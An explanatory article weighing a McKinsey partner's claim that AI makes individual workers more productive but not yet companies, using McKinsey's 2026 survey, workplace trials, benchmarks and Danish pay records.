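# Eric Kutcher's claim that AI makes workers more productive but not yet companies

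## What did Eric Kutcher say, and what would it mean for a company to become more productive?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, began to spread through offices after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies have spent heavily on it since, and people still argue over whether the spending has made those companies more productive. At McKinsey & Company's media day on October 7, 2026, Eric Kutcher, a senior partner at the consulting firm and chair of its North American business, said that AI makes individual employees more productive. But he said company-level gains have yet to appear outside software development.

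Kutcher trained as an engineer and has advised companies for 28 years. He is also McKinsey's former chief financial officer, according to Estrada (2026) in *McKinsey*, a newsletter for finance chiefs. McKinsey's media days are a series of events at which the firm's partners tell reporters what they think chief executives are facing. Journalists from Axios, the Wall Street Journal and the radio programme Marketplace moderated the panels at the 2023 event, which McKinsey wrote up in *A human in the loop is critical*. A partner speaking there can draw on client work that outsiders never see, so the claim deserves attention but needs checking against public evidence.

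The claim has three parts, and any one of them could be wrong while the other two hold.

The easiest part of the claim to test is that individual workers gain. Researchers can give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers, withhold it from the rest, and compare how much the two groups get done in an hour. Self-reports are weaker evidence. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their productivity.

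Kutcher's claim that companies outside software have not gained yet is harder to test. If nobody has seen gains, they may not exist, or they may be too small to separate from everything else that affects a company's results in a year. Refuting the claim would require finding companies outside software whose output per hour rose because of AI, and rose faster than at similar companies that did not use it. A forecast of future gains would not refute it, since he was talking about the present.

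Kutcher's exception for software is ambiguous. He might mean that software companies have become more productive, or only that software development teams have, including those at banks and retailers. The difference matters because a bank doesn't necessarily become more productive when its programmers write twice as much code.

McKinsey has used coding to showcase AI for some time. At the 2023 media day, one of its partners cited gains of 35 to 55 percent among clients' developers when they coded with generative AI. McKinsey's *Emerging ideas for leaders* (April 2026) called software development the "killer app" of agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and said leading companies were well on their way to twenty-fold productivity. Evidence that a developer codes 50 percent faster does not show that a company can become twenty times as productive.

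### What Kutcher had said before

Kutcher's earlier talks and interviews come close to the October claim and give some reasons for it, though he may have argued differently that day. In April 2025, Columbia Business School (2025) published an account of a talk he had given there. He said a McKinsey team had once spent several weeks solving a complex problem for a client. The firm then gave the same task and data to a group of AI agents, which produced a nearly identical result in several hours.

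The story is striking, but it is thin evidence. It involves a single problem, and the article does not describe that problem or explain who compared the two results and how. The article is also a summary rather than a transcript, which Columbia produced with AI assistance before a human editor reviewed it. And the agents started with the team's data, so their few hours exclude any time the consultants may have spent collecting it.

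Even if the story is exactly right, it would not show that McKinsey had become more productive. For that, the firm would have to take on more client work with the same consultants, or do the same work with fewer paid hours. Kutcher attributed the difficulty to people, saying that attempts at change in general fail "because people don't change."

The closest earlier version of Kutcher's October claim is in *How the best CEOs are meeting the AI moment*, an interview on McKinsey's podcast. The host, Lucia Rahilly, said that many companies were experimenting with AI but few were getting a meaningful return on their investment. Kutcher answered that companies had been deploying the technology and waiting for good things to happen. "And good things have happened," he said. "They just don't add up."

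In the same interview he called the arrival of AI "80 percent business transformation and 20 percent tech transformation". He meant that a company has to rethink its processes, and that installing the software is the smaller part of the job. He gave no measurements for these numbers, so they are best taken as a rule of thumb for where managers should put their effort.

Kutcher is not a sceptic about AI, though. He told Rahilly that companies whose chief executives sit and wait will not exist. In another interview, How Leaders Lead's *AI is about growth, not just productivity*, he advised leaders to build their AI strategy around growth because, he said, cutting costs inspires nobody. The contrast in that title is partly a matter of wording, since a company that sells more with the same staff has raised its productivity.

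### From a faster worker to a more productive company

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, whether for a person, a company or a country. Thier (2024) reports a simpler version in *AI isn’t yet capable of snapping up jobs*. At McKinsey's 2024 media day in New York, Kweilin Ellingrud, a director of the firm's research institute, explained growth in terms of "my number of workers and my output per worker". Drawing a conclusion about a company from one person's output can be misleading, because the company's productivity is calculated from its own output and the hours of everyone who works there.

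If a human customer-support agent answers 8 calls an hour alone and 10 with an AI assistant, the agent's individual productivity has risen by 25 percent, provided that callers get help as good as before. If 2 of every 10 callers ring back because the first answer was wrong, the agent still resolves only 8 calls an hour.

A company with 100 such agents, each on an eight-hour shift, pays for 800 hours a day and answers 6,400 calls. With the assistant, those calls need only 640 hours. But if no more customers call and everyone still works a full shift, the company still pays for 800 hours and answers 6,400 calls, and gains only 160 hours of slack. Its output remains 8 calls per paid hour, even though every agent has become faster.

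The company can turn the slack into productivity by answering more calls, up to 8,000 in the same 800 hours, or by paying for only 640 hours. Either would bring it to 10 calls per paid hour. It can also move people to other work, but then the gain depends on the value of that work, which a count of calls doesn't measure. Estrada suggests that finance chiefs look into whether employees use the freed time to serve customers better, develop ideas or take on harder problems, or whether the old tasks just take less time. Ramine Tinati, who leads an AI centre at the consultancy Accenture, said at a conference in Singapore covered by Fortune (2025) that when employees get a faster tool, "they do it faster and then go for coffee breaks".

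The size of the department also matters. Suppose the support department accounts for a tenth of the hours the company pays for, so that the whole company pays for 8,000 hours a day. Cutting 160 of them, with the company's output unchanged, raises its productivity by about 2 percent. A good or bad year for sales could easily hide a gain of that size, so an outsider may see no sign in the company's accounts of a real 25 percent improvement in one department.

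Calls are at least easy to count, but the output of much office work is less obvious, and people end up counting whatever the tool speeds up. Six days before the media day, Pralong (2026), another McKinsey senior partner, gave the example in *McKinsey senior partner* of a hypothetical bank that saves two days by using AI to read the documents for small-business loans. If the application then waits for separate handoffs among the sales, credit, compliance and operations departments, the customer may see little improvement. The bank's output is sound loans, and documents read per hour measures only one step in producing them.

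A company also pays for things other than hours, so its productivity has a narrow measure, output per paid hour, and a broad one, output relative to all the inputs it buys, including software. A company can do well on the first measure while doing badly on the second. Suppose the support agents cost $24 an hour. At 8 calls an hour, each call costs $3.00 in wages, and at 10 it costs $2.40. If the AI assistant costs 60 cents a call, the total is back at $3.00. Output per hour has risen by 25 percent, but output per dollar has not changed.

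Profit is a separate measure, the income a company has left after its costs. Suppose the company answers calls for other businesses, charges $3.50 a call, and has cut its paid hours to match the faster work. To keep the sums short, this example counts only wages as a cost and leaves out the price of the assistant.

| | Before AI | With AI | After rivals adopt it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per paid hour | 8 | 10 | 10 |
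| Wage cost per call | $3.00 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Price per call | $3.50 | $3.50 | $2.90 |
| Profit per call | $0.50 | $1.10 | $0.50 |

At first the company keeps the whole saving, and its profit per call more than doubles. Then its rivals buy the same assistant and lower their prices, so it has to cut its prices too. In the last column, the company is 25 percent more productive than before AI but earns the same profit per call. The saving of 60 cents per call goes to its customers. If the agents had bargained for higher wages, some of it would have gone to them.

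Profit figures are therefore an imperfect test of what Kutcher said about productivity. The one McKinsey's partners quote most readily is that 37 percent of organisations report some positive effect of AI on their earnings, according to Pralong. A company outside that 37 percent may have become more productive and passed the benefit on, while one inside it may have used AI to set higher prices, which raises profit without anyone producing more in an hour. Profit and productivity often move together, and profit may be a fair stand-in over a short period, before rivals catch up. Over a longer period, it can miss gains that have gone to customers.

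### McKinsey's interest in the answer

McKinsey makes money by helping companies solve the problem Kutcher describes. Companies would have little need for a consultant if they became more productive just by buying AI tools, but if four-fifths of the task is changing the business, most of it is the kind of work McKinsey sells. Pralong, who also tells executives that faster tools are not enough, leads the firm's Transformation Practice.

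McKinsey also works with companies that sell AI. It collaborates with Cursor, whose platform lets developers hand coding work to AI agents, and Cursor has named it a "Benchmark Partner". In the announcement on McKinsey's website, senior partner Martin Harrysson distinguishes between individual and company gains, much as Kutcher does. He says "Cursor can accelerate what an individual developer does", while the larger opportunity is to reshape how the whole enterprise builds software. McKinsey's part of the collaboration includes redesigning the workflow, training people and measuring the results, partly with Cursor's data on how developers use the product.

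The Cursor announcement is somewhat at odds with Kutcher's claim of October 7. He singled out software development as the field where company-level gains have appeared. Yet McKinsey is selling clients help in this same field on the ground that faster developers do not by themselves make a company perform better, and another of its partners says in the announcement that business leaders "often end up stuck in pilots". Both can be true if a few software organisations have made company-level gains and the rest have not, but then the exception is narrower than it sounds.

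Kutcher also had a reason not to say this. McKinsey has spent years telling companies that AI is worth a great deal, and around the time of the 2023 media day it estimated that generative AI could add the equivalent of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. When the chair of its largest home market says three years later that companies outside software have no productivity gains to show, he is admitting that clients' spending on AI has so far brought poor returns, and some of those clients presumably paid for McKinsey's advice. People seldom volunteer that sort of thing about their own trade unless they think it is true.

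The admission hurts McKinsey less than it might seem, however, because a client disappointed with its software is a good prospect for a consultant. On balance, Kutcher's interest gives more reason to doubt his solution than his account of the problem, because the claim that reorganisation will fix things is only useful to McKinsey, while the claim that companies have little to show is also awkward for it. Agreement from other consultants adds little support. Tinati followed his remark about coffee breaks by saying that the breaks lose their meaning "if you reinvent the work", and Accenture, like McKinsey, charges companies for help with reinventing it.

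## What does McKinsey's own survey show?

The published evidence closest to Kutcher's claim is his own firm's *The state of AI in 2026*, the latest round of a survey McKinsey has run for almost a decade. It was released on August 25, 2026, six weeks before the media day. Eighty percent of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit). About 6 percent were what McKinsey calls "AI high performers", meaning they attribute at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and say their organisation has seen "significant" value from it.

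The results look much like Kutcher's claim, in that many workers gained but few companies did. But McKinsey did not measure anyone's output per hour, and the gap between 80 and 37 is easy to overinterpret.

### Who answered, and what McKinsey asked them

McKinsey ran the survey online from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and 1,719 people in 97 countries took part, across a wide range of industries and job levels. Thirty-six percent of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP so that countries with many respondents would not count for too much.

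Weighting by country doesn't correct for who chooses to take part. McKinsey recruits for its global surveys through a panel that people apply to join, and it offers members an early look at the findings and invitations to webcasts. The surveys are in English. People who join are probably keener on new management ideas, including AI, than the average employee.

The respondents were also mostly senior. McKinsey put the productivity question only to the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs. Of these, 654 were top executives and another 424 were other executives or senior managers, together nearly three-quarters of the group. Only 195 were individual contributors, employees who manage nobody. Seniority seems to have made little difference to the answer, since the share reporting better productivity ranged from 76 to 81 percent across the four job levels. Still, 195 people are a small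 sample for drawing conclusions about ordinary staff.

McKinsey asked these people to think about their use of AI tools at work and say "which of the following describe your experience". One option was that AI improves their productivity, which someone could choose whether they save five minutes a week or half of every workday. The list also included negative answers, such as more stress or mental fatigue, and 47 percent of midlevel managers and individual contributors chose at least one negative answer, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior managers.

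McKinsey prints neither the wording of the EBIT question nor the number of people who answered it.

### What the gap between 80 and 37 percent can show

The 80 percent are respondents describing themselves and the 37 percent are respondents describing their organisations, so the 43-point difference is not the share of companies wasting their workers' gains. A manager who writes reports in half the time can say that AI has made her more productive even if none of her colleagues use it. She can say that it has raised her company's EBIT only if the effect is large enough for someone to notice in the results of the whole business.

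The same survey panel answered both questions, so the subtraction does at least give a rough minimum. Even if everyone who reported an effect on profit also felt more productive, roughly four in ten respondents felt more productive without reporting any effect on profit. The exact share depends on who answered the EBIT question.

Some of those people may not know. An employee sees her own work but rarely the company's accounts, let alone what they would have looked like without AI. The previous year's edition, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), reported answers to a related question about profitability. Thirty-six percent said AI had improved it, 36 percent said AI had made no difference, and 26 percent said they didn't know. If the 2026 respondents were similar, many of the 63 percent who reported no gain in EBIT were unsure.

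Both figures are self-reported. People can misjudge how much faster a tool makes them, as at least one experiment with programmers has found, and executives who approved an AI budget have a reason to see results from it. These errors would probably inflate both figures, as would a panel of AI enthusiasts. The 80 percent is therefore weak evidence of individual gains, but the 37 percent is more informative because it is low even though respondents had reasons to overstate it.

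A company can also become more productive without making more profit, as happened once the call-centre company had passed its saving on to customers. Spending on AI reduces EBIT too, but few workers think about that spending when they judge their own speed.

The most serious weakness is that neither figure measures the size of a gain, though the definition of a high performer allows a rough estimate. For a company with $40 million in wages and $10 million in EBIT, five percent of EBIT is $500,000. That equals 1.25 percent of wages, or half an hour of each employee's 40-hour week. If AI cost nothing and the company could turn that half hour a week into lower costs, it would meet the profit half of the definition. A company with the same wages and $30 million in EBIT would need an hour and a half.

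These are modest amounts of time, yet only about 6 percent of respondents put their organisation in the high-performer group. Many workers may be saving less than half an hour a week. Or they may be saving more, but the money may be going to customers and AI suppliers, or their companies may not be turning the time into money. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Dan Tinkoff, who co-wrote the report, favours the last. In McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*, he says that a tool can speed up an existing task, while redesigning the workflow can change the economics of the whole process.

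### How gains could grow while the share stays flat

The profit figures barely changed between the two surveys, although companies were using AI more widely. In the table, "scaling" means expanding the use of AI beyond a trial, and a large organisation has at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

| Share of respondents reporting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scaling across the organisation | 38% | 44% |
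| AI agents scaling in at least one department, large organisations | 27% | 40% |
| AI agents scaling in at least one department, smaller organisations | 22% | 22% |
| Any positive effect of AI on EBIT | 39% | 37% |
| High-performer status | 6% | 6% |

The drop from 39 to 37 percent is too small to show a real decline. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points in either direction, so the true share may have fallen somewhat or risen by a point.

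Companies' gains from AI could grow even if the share of companies reporting a gain stayed flat. Imagine ten companies, four of which make some profit from AI. In the first year AI adds 1 percent to the EBIT of each of the four, and in the second year it adds 4 percent. Their gains have quadrupled, but four companies in ten report a gain in both years. The share of high performers doesn't change either, because all four companies are still below 5 percent. Singla and colleagues found that most respondents who reported any effect in 2025 put it at less than 5 percent of EBIT, so there was plenty of room for this kind of growth.

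But if gains were growing fast at many companies, some should have crossed the 5 percent threshold, and the high-performer group should have grown. McKinsey counted 92 high performers among 1,521 respondents whose organisations use AI. With numbers that small, a rise of one percentage point could go unnoticed, but a doubling would almost certainly have shown up.

In the survey, a respondent at a multinational counts no more than one in the same country at a firm of fifty people, and nearly all of the year's growth in AI agents came from large organisations. If profits rose at a few very large companies, the total gain could have grown substantially while the share of respondents reporting a gain hardly changed. This is only a possibility, because McKinsey does not split the EBIT answers by company size.

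It may also be too early to expect much from agents. Large organisations often have them running in at least one department, but the share using them in any given department is small. Across all respondents, 12 percent are scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey.

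### Software engineering in the survey

Kutcher described software development as a clear exception, but respondents to McKinsey's survey reported cost savings from AI more often in several other departments. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in software engineering, about 33 percent said it had lowered that department's costs over the past year. The figure was 41 percent for supply chain management, 38 percent for service operations and 37 percent for manufacturing. Only 4 percent reported a cut of at least a fifth in software engineering, compared with 7 percent in service operations.

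A year earlier, software engineering had tied with manufacturing for first place at 56 percent, a result that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces. McKinsey then changed the question, so the fall to 33 percent does not show that the savings shrank. In 2025 it asked about particular uses of AI and grouped the answers by department, while in 2026 it asked about each department as a whole. Every department's share in 2026 was below the lowest share from 2025, which suggests that the new question explains much of the drop.

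The new question is also a better test of Kutcher's claim. A tool that writes test code may save a department money on testing even if the department's total costs don't change.

Software engineering does somewhat better on revenue. About 31 percent of respondents said AI had raised revenue there, behind marketing and sales at 37 percent and product development at 36 percent. But 11 percent reported an increase of more than a tenth, a larger share than for any other department McKinsey lists. The results would look like this if a few software teams had large gains and many had little gain.

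Some of the benefit of faster programming may also appear outside the software department. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with AI coding tools instead. The purchasing budget then shows the saving, while the software department bears the cost of building and maintaining the replacement. The cost figures for software engineering could therefore understate what AI coding is worth to a company, but they still don't support the idea that software is far ahead.

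The survey also casts doubt on the other half of the claim, that companies outside software have no results to show from AI. Only 208 respondents worked for technology companies. Even if all of them had reported an effect on EBIT, they would make up about a third of the people who did. That leaves at least 350 respondents in other industries, before weighting, who say AI has raised their organisation's profit.

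Taken at face value, the respondents' answers conflict with Kutcher's claim if he meant that only software companies have gained. There is no conflict if the profit came from programming teams at banks and retailers, or if AI raised profit without raising output per hour. The conflict is also smaller if he meant gains large enough to matter, since most of the effects respondents report are probably small.

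### A return on the way, or no progress?

McKinsey subtitled its report *On the road to ROI* (return on investment). TechRadar's *Well it's about time* echoed this in a headline that put AI on the road "at last". The headline of ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* described AI as "finally paying off for enterprises", though the article also said that the share reporting an effect on earnings was the same as a year before.

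Other outlets emphasized the lack of movement. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) told accountants that for most enterprises the gains were not yet turning into earnings growth. Estrada (2026), in *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work*, wrote that just 37 percent saw a "meaningful" impact on EBIT. That wording overstates AI's effect, because the 37 percent includes anyone who reported even a small positive effect. The 6 percent in the high-performer group are a better guide to how many see a meaningful effect.

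The optimistic reading rests mostly on the effort companies are putting into AI. More organisations are scaling it, and 60 percent of respondents expect theirs to spend more on it over the next year. McKinsey itself concedes that organisations' conviction about AI is growing faster than the financial returns they can attribute to it. Managers may be right to expect those returns, but their recent forecasts about AI have been poor. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had.

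Kutcher's claim is about the present, so the flat share that the press emphasised is the better guide. The workforce answers point the same way, though less directly. Two-thirds of respondents said AI had caused little or no change in headcount. Unless their employees now work fewer hours, those organisations can have become more productive only by producing more, and McKinsey published no figures on their output.

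## How much more productive does AI make individual workers outside software?

McKinsey asked people whether AI had made them more productive. Other researchers have given people AI tools and measured the results, and most of the gains they find are modest over a whole working week. Customer-support agents at one company solved 15 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. Office workers who got AI in their email and documents spent just over an hour less on email each week, about 3 percent of their working time. In short experiments on a single task, people have finished 25 or even 40 percent sooner. Much of the confusion about AI at work comes from quoting these figures as if they applied to a whole job.

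Nearly all the workplace measurements involve AI models from 2024 or earlier. Today's models are far better, but few published trials measure their effect on people doing their ordinary jobs.

### Customer support

Support work is easy to measure because companies record every chat and count the problems solved. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large American company that sells business software. The agents, most of whom worked from the Philippines, answered small-business owners' technical questions by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT came out, the company began giving some of them an assistant that ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and 1,636 agents eventually used it. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, which agents were free to ignore.

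Apart from a small pilot, the company did not choose at random which agents got the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's change after getting the assistant with the change among agents who did not have it. After allowing for experience and the time of year, they found that the assistant increased the number of chats agents resolved per hour by 15 percent. The unadjusted increase was 25 percent, from 2.0 chats an hour to 2.5, partly because support agents improve with practice anyway.

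That figure counts only chats in which the agent solved the problem. Agents finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of the problems. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

A randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, found a much smaller gain. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them an assistant that ran on its own Qwen models. Those with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent sooner, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter overall. Their customers rated the service slightly higher and came back with the same problem just as often.

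The effect was small partly because agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would still have cut chat time by just 4.1 percent. The assistant mainly helped agents diagnose problems and propose solutions. Diagnosis took 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by only about 8 percent. At the American company, chats lasted 40 minutes and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong, so the assistant could save more time. Chat length is also a cruder measure than problems solved per hour, because Alibaba's agents handle two or three chats at once.

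### Email, meetings and documents

Microsoft ran the largest trial of AI in general office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Each firm kept these assignments for six months at some point between September 2023 and October 2024, and Microsoft's software logged how long people spent in each program.

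Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours, and by an estimated 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half the weeks. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time.

Little else changed. Workers used Copilot most often in video meetings, yet they spent as long in meetings on average as colleagues without it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a previous report on the experiment, found that meeting time rose significantly at as many firms as it fell. Workers with Copilot didn't complete more documents either. The main sign of faster output was that regular Copilot users finished documents edited by several colleagues about three days sooner, out of an average of twelve.

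If workers still got the same work done, saving 1.3 hours out of 40 made them about 3 percent more productive. The trial didn't measure whether they did, because its logs record time spent in programs, not the value of the work. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, and its marketing staff recruited the firms. But they also reported a result unfavorable to Microsoft, finding that the product had no effect on meetings, where people used it most.

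Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, measured the quality of work instead of its speed. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing an idea for their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

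Proposals from people working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those from people working alone without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted proposal beat about 64 percent of the unaided ones. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than unaided individuals, so one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than unaided individuals, barely more than one person with AI.

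Taken literally, the result means that AI can double output per hour, since one person with AI produced in a day what had taken two people without it. But the work covered only the earliest stage of product development, and a company has much more to do before it can sell a new razor. The AI-assisted proposals were also more than twice as long as the unaided ones (nearly 900 words versus about 380), and the judges may have partly rewarded length.

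### Why a gain on one task shrinks over a week

The most quoted figures come from two 2023 experiments, whose results Lijo (2026) compares in *Counting the Bandages*. In one, people who used ChatGPT for professional writing tasks took 40 percent less time and earned better grades. In the other, management consultants who used GPT-4 took 25 percent less time on tasks that suited the model and produced better work.

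Suppose a writing task of this kind fills 4 hours of someone's 40-hour week. Doing it in 40 percent less time saves 1.6 hours, or 4 percent of the week. The worker now does the same work in 38.4 hours, so output per hour rises by 4.2 percent. The whole job would take 40 percent less time only if AI sped up the rest of it by as much.

Chats make up nearly all of a support agent's job, so a gain on each chat raises their productivity over the week by nearly as much. This helps explain why their gain is 15 percent when the gain for office staff is about 3 percent.

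Even the 4 percent saving depends on the worker using the tool every time. In experiments, researchers choose a task that suits the AI and tell people to use it, but in an ordinary week people have to find out for themselves where it helps. In the Copilot trial, the average worker with access used the tool in 41 percent of the weeks, and one in ten never used it. Dillon and colleagues found that usage ranged from 6 percent of weeks at the firm that used it least to 75 percent at the firm that used it most. If our imaginary writer uses AI for only half of her writing, she saves 48 minutes, or 2 percent of her week.

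Someone also has to check what the AI wrote. Lijo, an independent researcher, imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the figures against the source documents, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes. The second analyst looks faster, but whoever later finds the two wrong figures will have to spend time correcting them. Many experiments stop timing when the worker hands in the task, so they miss this later work unless they also measure quality.

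### Who gains most

In most of these studies, new and less skilled workers gain the most. At the American software company, the less skilled and less experienced support agents solved about 30 percent more problems an hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unaided agents with more than six months' experience. The most experienced agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little.

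This may be because engineers trained the assistant on the company's past chats and marked the ones that top performers had handled, so its suggestions pass on habits that good agents already have. Agents seem to keep some of these habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still performed better than they had before they started using it.

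At Alibaba, the best agents got worse in some respects. Those in the top fifth by earlier customer ratings received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well, because top performers who used it spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly. None of them had been in the job for a year, so the decline can't be explained by veterans refusing to change.

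A similar pattern appears outside companies when people are compared by education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, ran a randomised online experiment in which adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained most. But part of the benefit depended on having the AI. When the 1,174 participants went on to an exercise without it, the better-educated were still ahead.

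Procter & Gamble's results do not support the idea that novices gain more from AI. Employees who developed products as a core part of their job gained 0.43 standard deviations from working with AI, while those who rarely did so gained 0.32, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Skill at using AI is also separate from experience in a job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with either an AI model or traditional materials. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit from AI. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse than they would have without AI.

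A company's average gain therefore depends on how experienced its staff are. By industry estimates, 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year, so contact centres always have many novices. A department full of long-serving specialists would probably gain less from a similar assistant.

### Where AI lowers quality

The clearest loss of quality was in the 2023 experiment with consultants. Besides the tasks that suited GPT-4, the researchers chose one that looked like ordinary consulting work but the model handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 finished this task sooner than those without it, but got it wrong more often. Lijo reports the times and shares of correct answers below, and the hourly figures are calculated from them.

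| | Average time | Correct | Correct answers per hour | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 1.37 | 0.92 |

Consultants with AI produced correct answers almost as fast as those without it. Nearly all of the apparent gain in speed came from extra wrong answers, and the group told how to prompt the model produced the most wrong answers. Lijo calculates that AI would be worth using on this task only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. A mistake that a colleague spots straight away might take less time than that to fix, but one that a client acts on would take far longer.

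The researchers picked the task to expose a weakness, so the experiment doesn't measure how often consultants face tasks like it. It does show that experienced professionals can fail to notice when they are facing one. At Procter & Gamble, judgement also suffered a little, even though the finished work improved. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. According to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, those with AI chose their best idea about 37 percent of the time, against about 50 percent for pairs without it. The ideas produced with AI were good enough on average to make up for the poorer choice.

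AI can also improve people's work while slowing them down. In an experiment that Lijo includes in his comparison, doctors with AI spent about two minutes longer on each case and reasoned better about it. A study that measured only time would have recorded a loss of productivity.

### Do the old figures still hold?

AI models have become much better since these trials. The best AI agent of 2024 completed 43 percent of the office tasks in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent in 2026. Simple errors have become rare in some kinds of work. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model, made no mistakes when Lijo had it copy and calculate figures from company filings for 140 briefs.

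The best models still fail fairly often at harder work. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave ten models completed audit workpapers and told them to correct any errors. The model that improved the papers most, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the share that passed every check from 29 to 62 percent. On the benchmark's main tasks, models typically took seven to twelve minutes to do work that would take an auditor an estimated two to twelve hours. Those estimates leave out the time a senior auditor would spend reviewing and correcting the result, so they don't establish how much time an audit firm would save.

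Review can eat up most of a spectacular saving. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of professional tasks that take a human expert 404 minutes on average, and OpenAI announced that AI models could complete them roughly 100 times faster. GPT-5, its leading model of 2025, needed about 4.5 minutes for a draft. But an expert then needed 109 minutes to review it, and graders preferred the draft to a human expert's work only 39 percent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 percent from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes:

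4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360

That makes the expert 12 percent more productive. If the AI gets several attempts at a draft, GDPval puts the gain at up to 39 percent. Newer models should increase the gain, because experts will need to redo fewer drafts. But Lijo points out that even if every draft were perfect, an expert who still spent 109 minutes reviewing each one could work only about 3.6 times as fast. To exceed that, experts would have to review faster or stop reviewing some of the work.

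These are calculations from benchmarks, and few trials of current tools inside companies have published results yet. Researchers at Harvard Business School registered *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial planned for February 2026 at a large enterprise. It compares AI agents developed with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and the standard version of Copilot, but the registry entry contains no results. Another registered field experiment, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, is due to run until February 2027. Publication is also slow. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial at Alibaba in which support workers supervised an AI system that handled some chats itself.

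Usage has grown much faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent by company staff and academics, found that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest outside software development. At OpenAI, the typical employee in a legal role used AI to generate 13 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. But that doesn't mean the employee did 13 times as much legal work.

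The older trials are therefore best taken as evidence of what assistants that suggest text could do for people by 2024. They probably understate what a skilled user can get from an agent today, but without trials of agents it is hard to say by how much.

### What Danish pay records show

Trials follow people at companies that agreed to take part. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked more widely, linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official monthly records of their pay and hours through December 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including marketing, IT support and teaching.

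The workers reported saving 2.8 percent of their time on average, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, which covered the study's first version. That is about an hour in a full-time week, close to the 1.3 hours in the Copilot trial. The agreement is reassuring because the workers' figure is self-reported and the Copilot figure comes from software logs, though the latter counts only email. The headline is wrong to say AI isn't saving time, since the workers reported saving a little.

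Humlum and Vestergaard used official records to compare changes in pay and hours between people who had taken up chatbots and people who had not. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for heavy users, early adopters and workers who said they had gained a lot.

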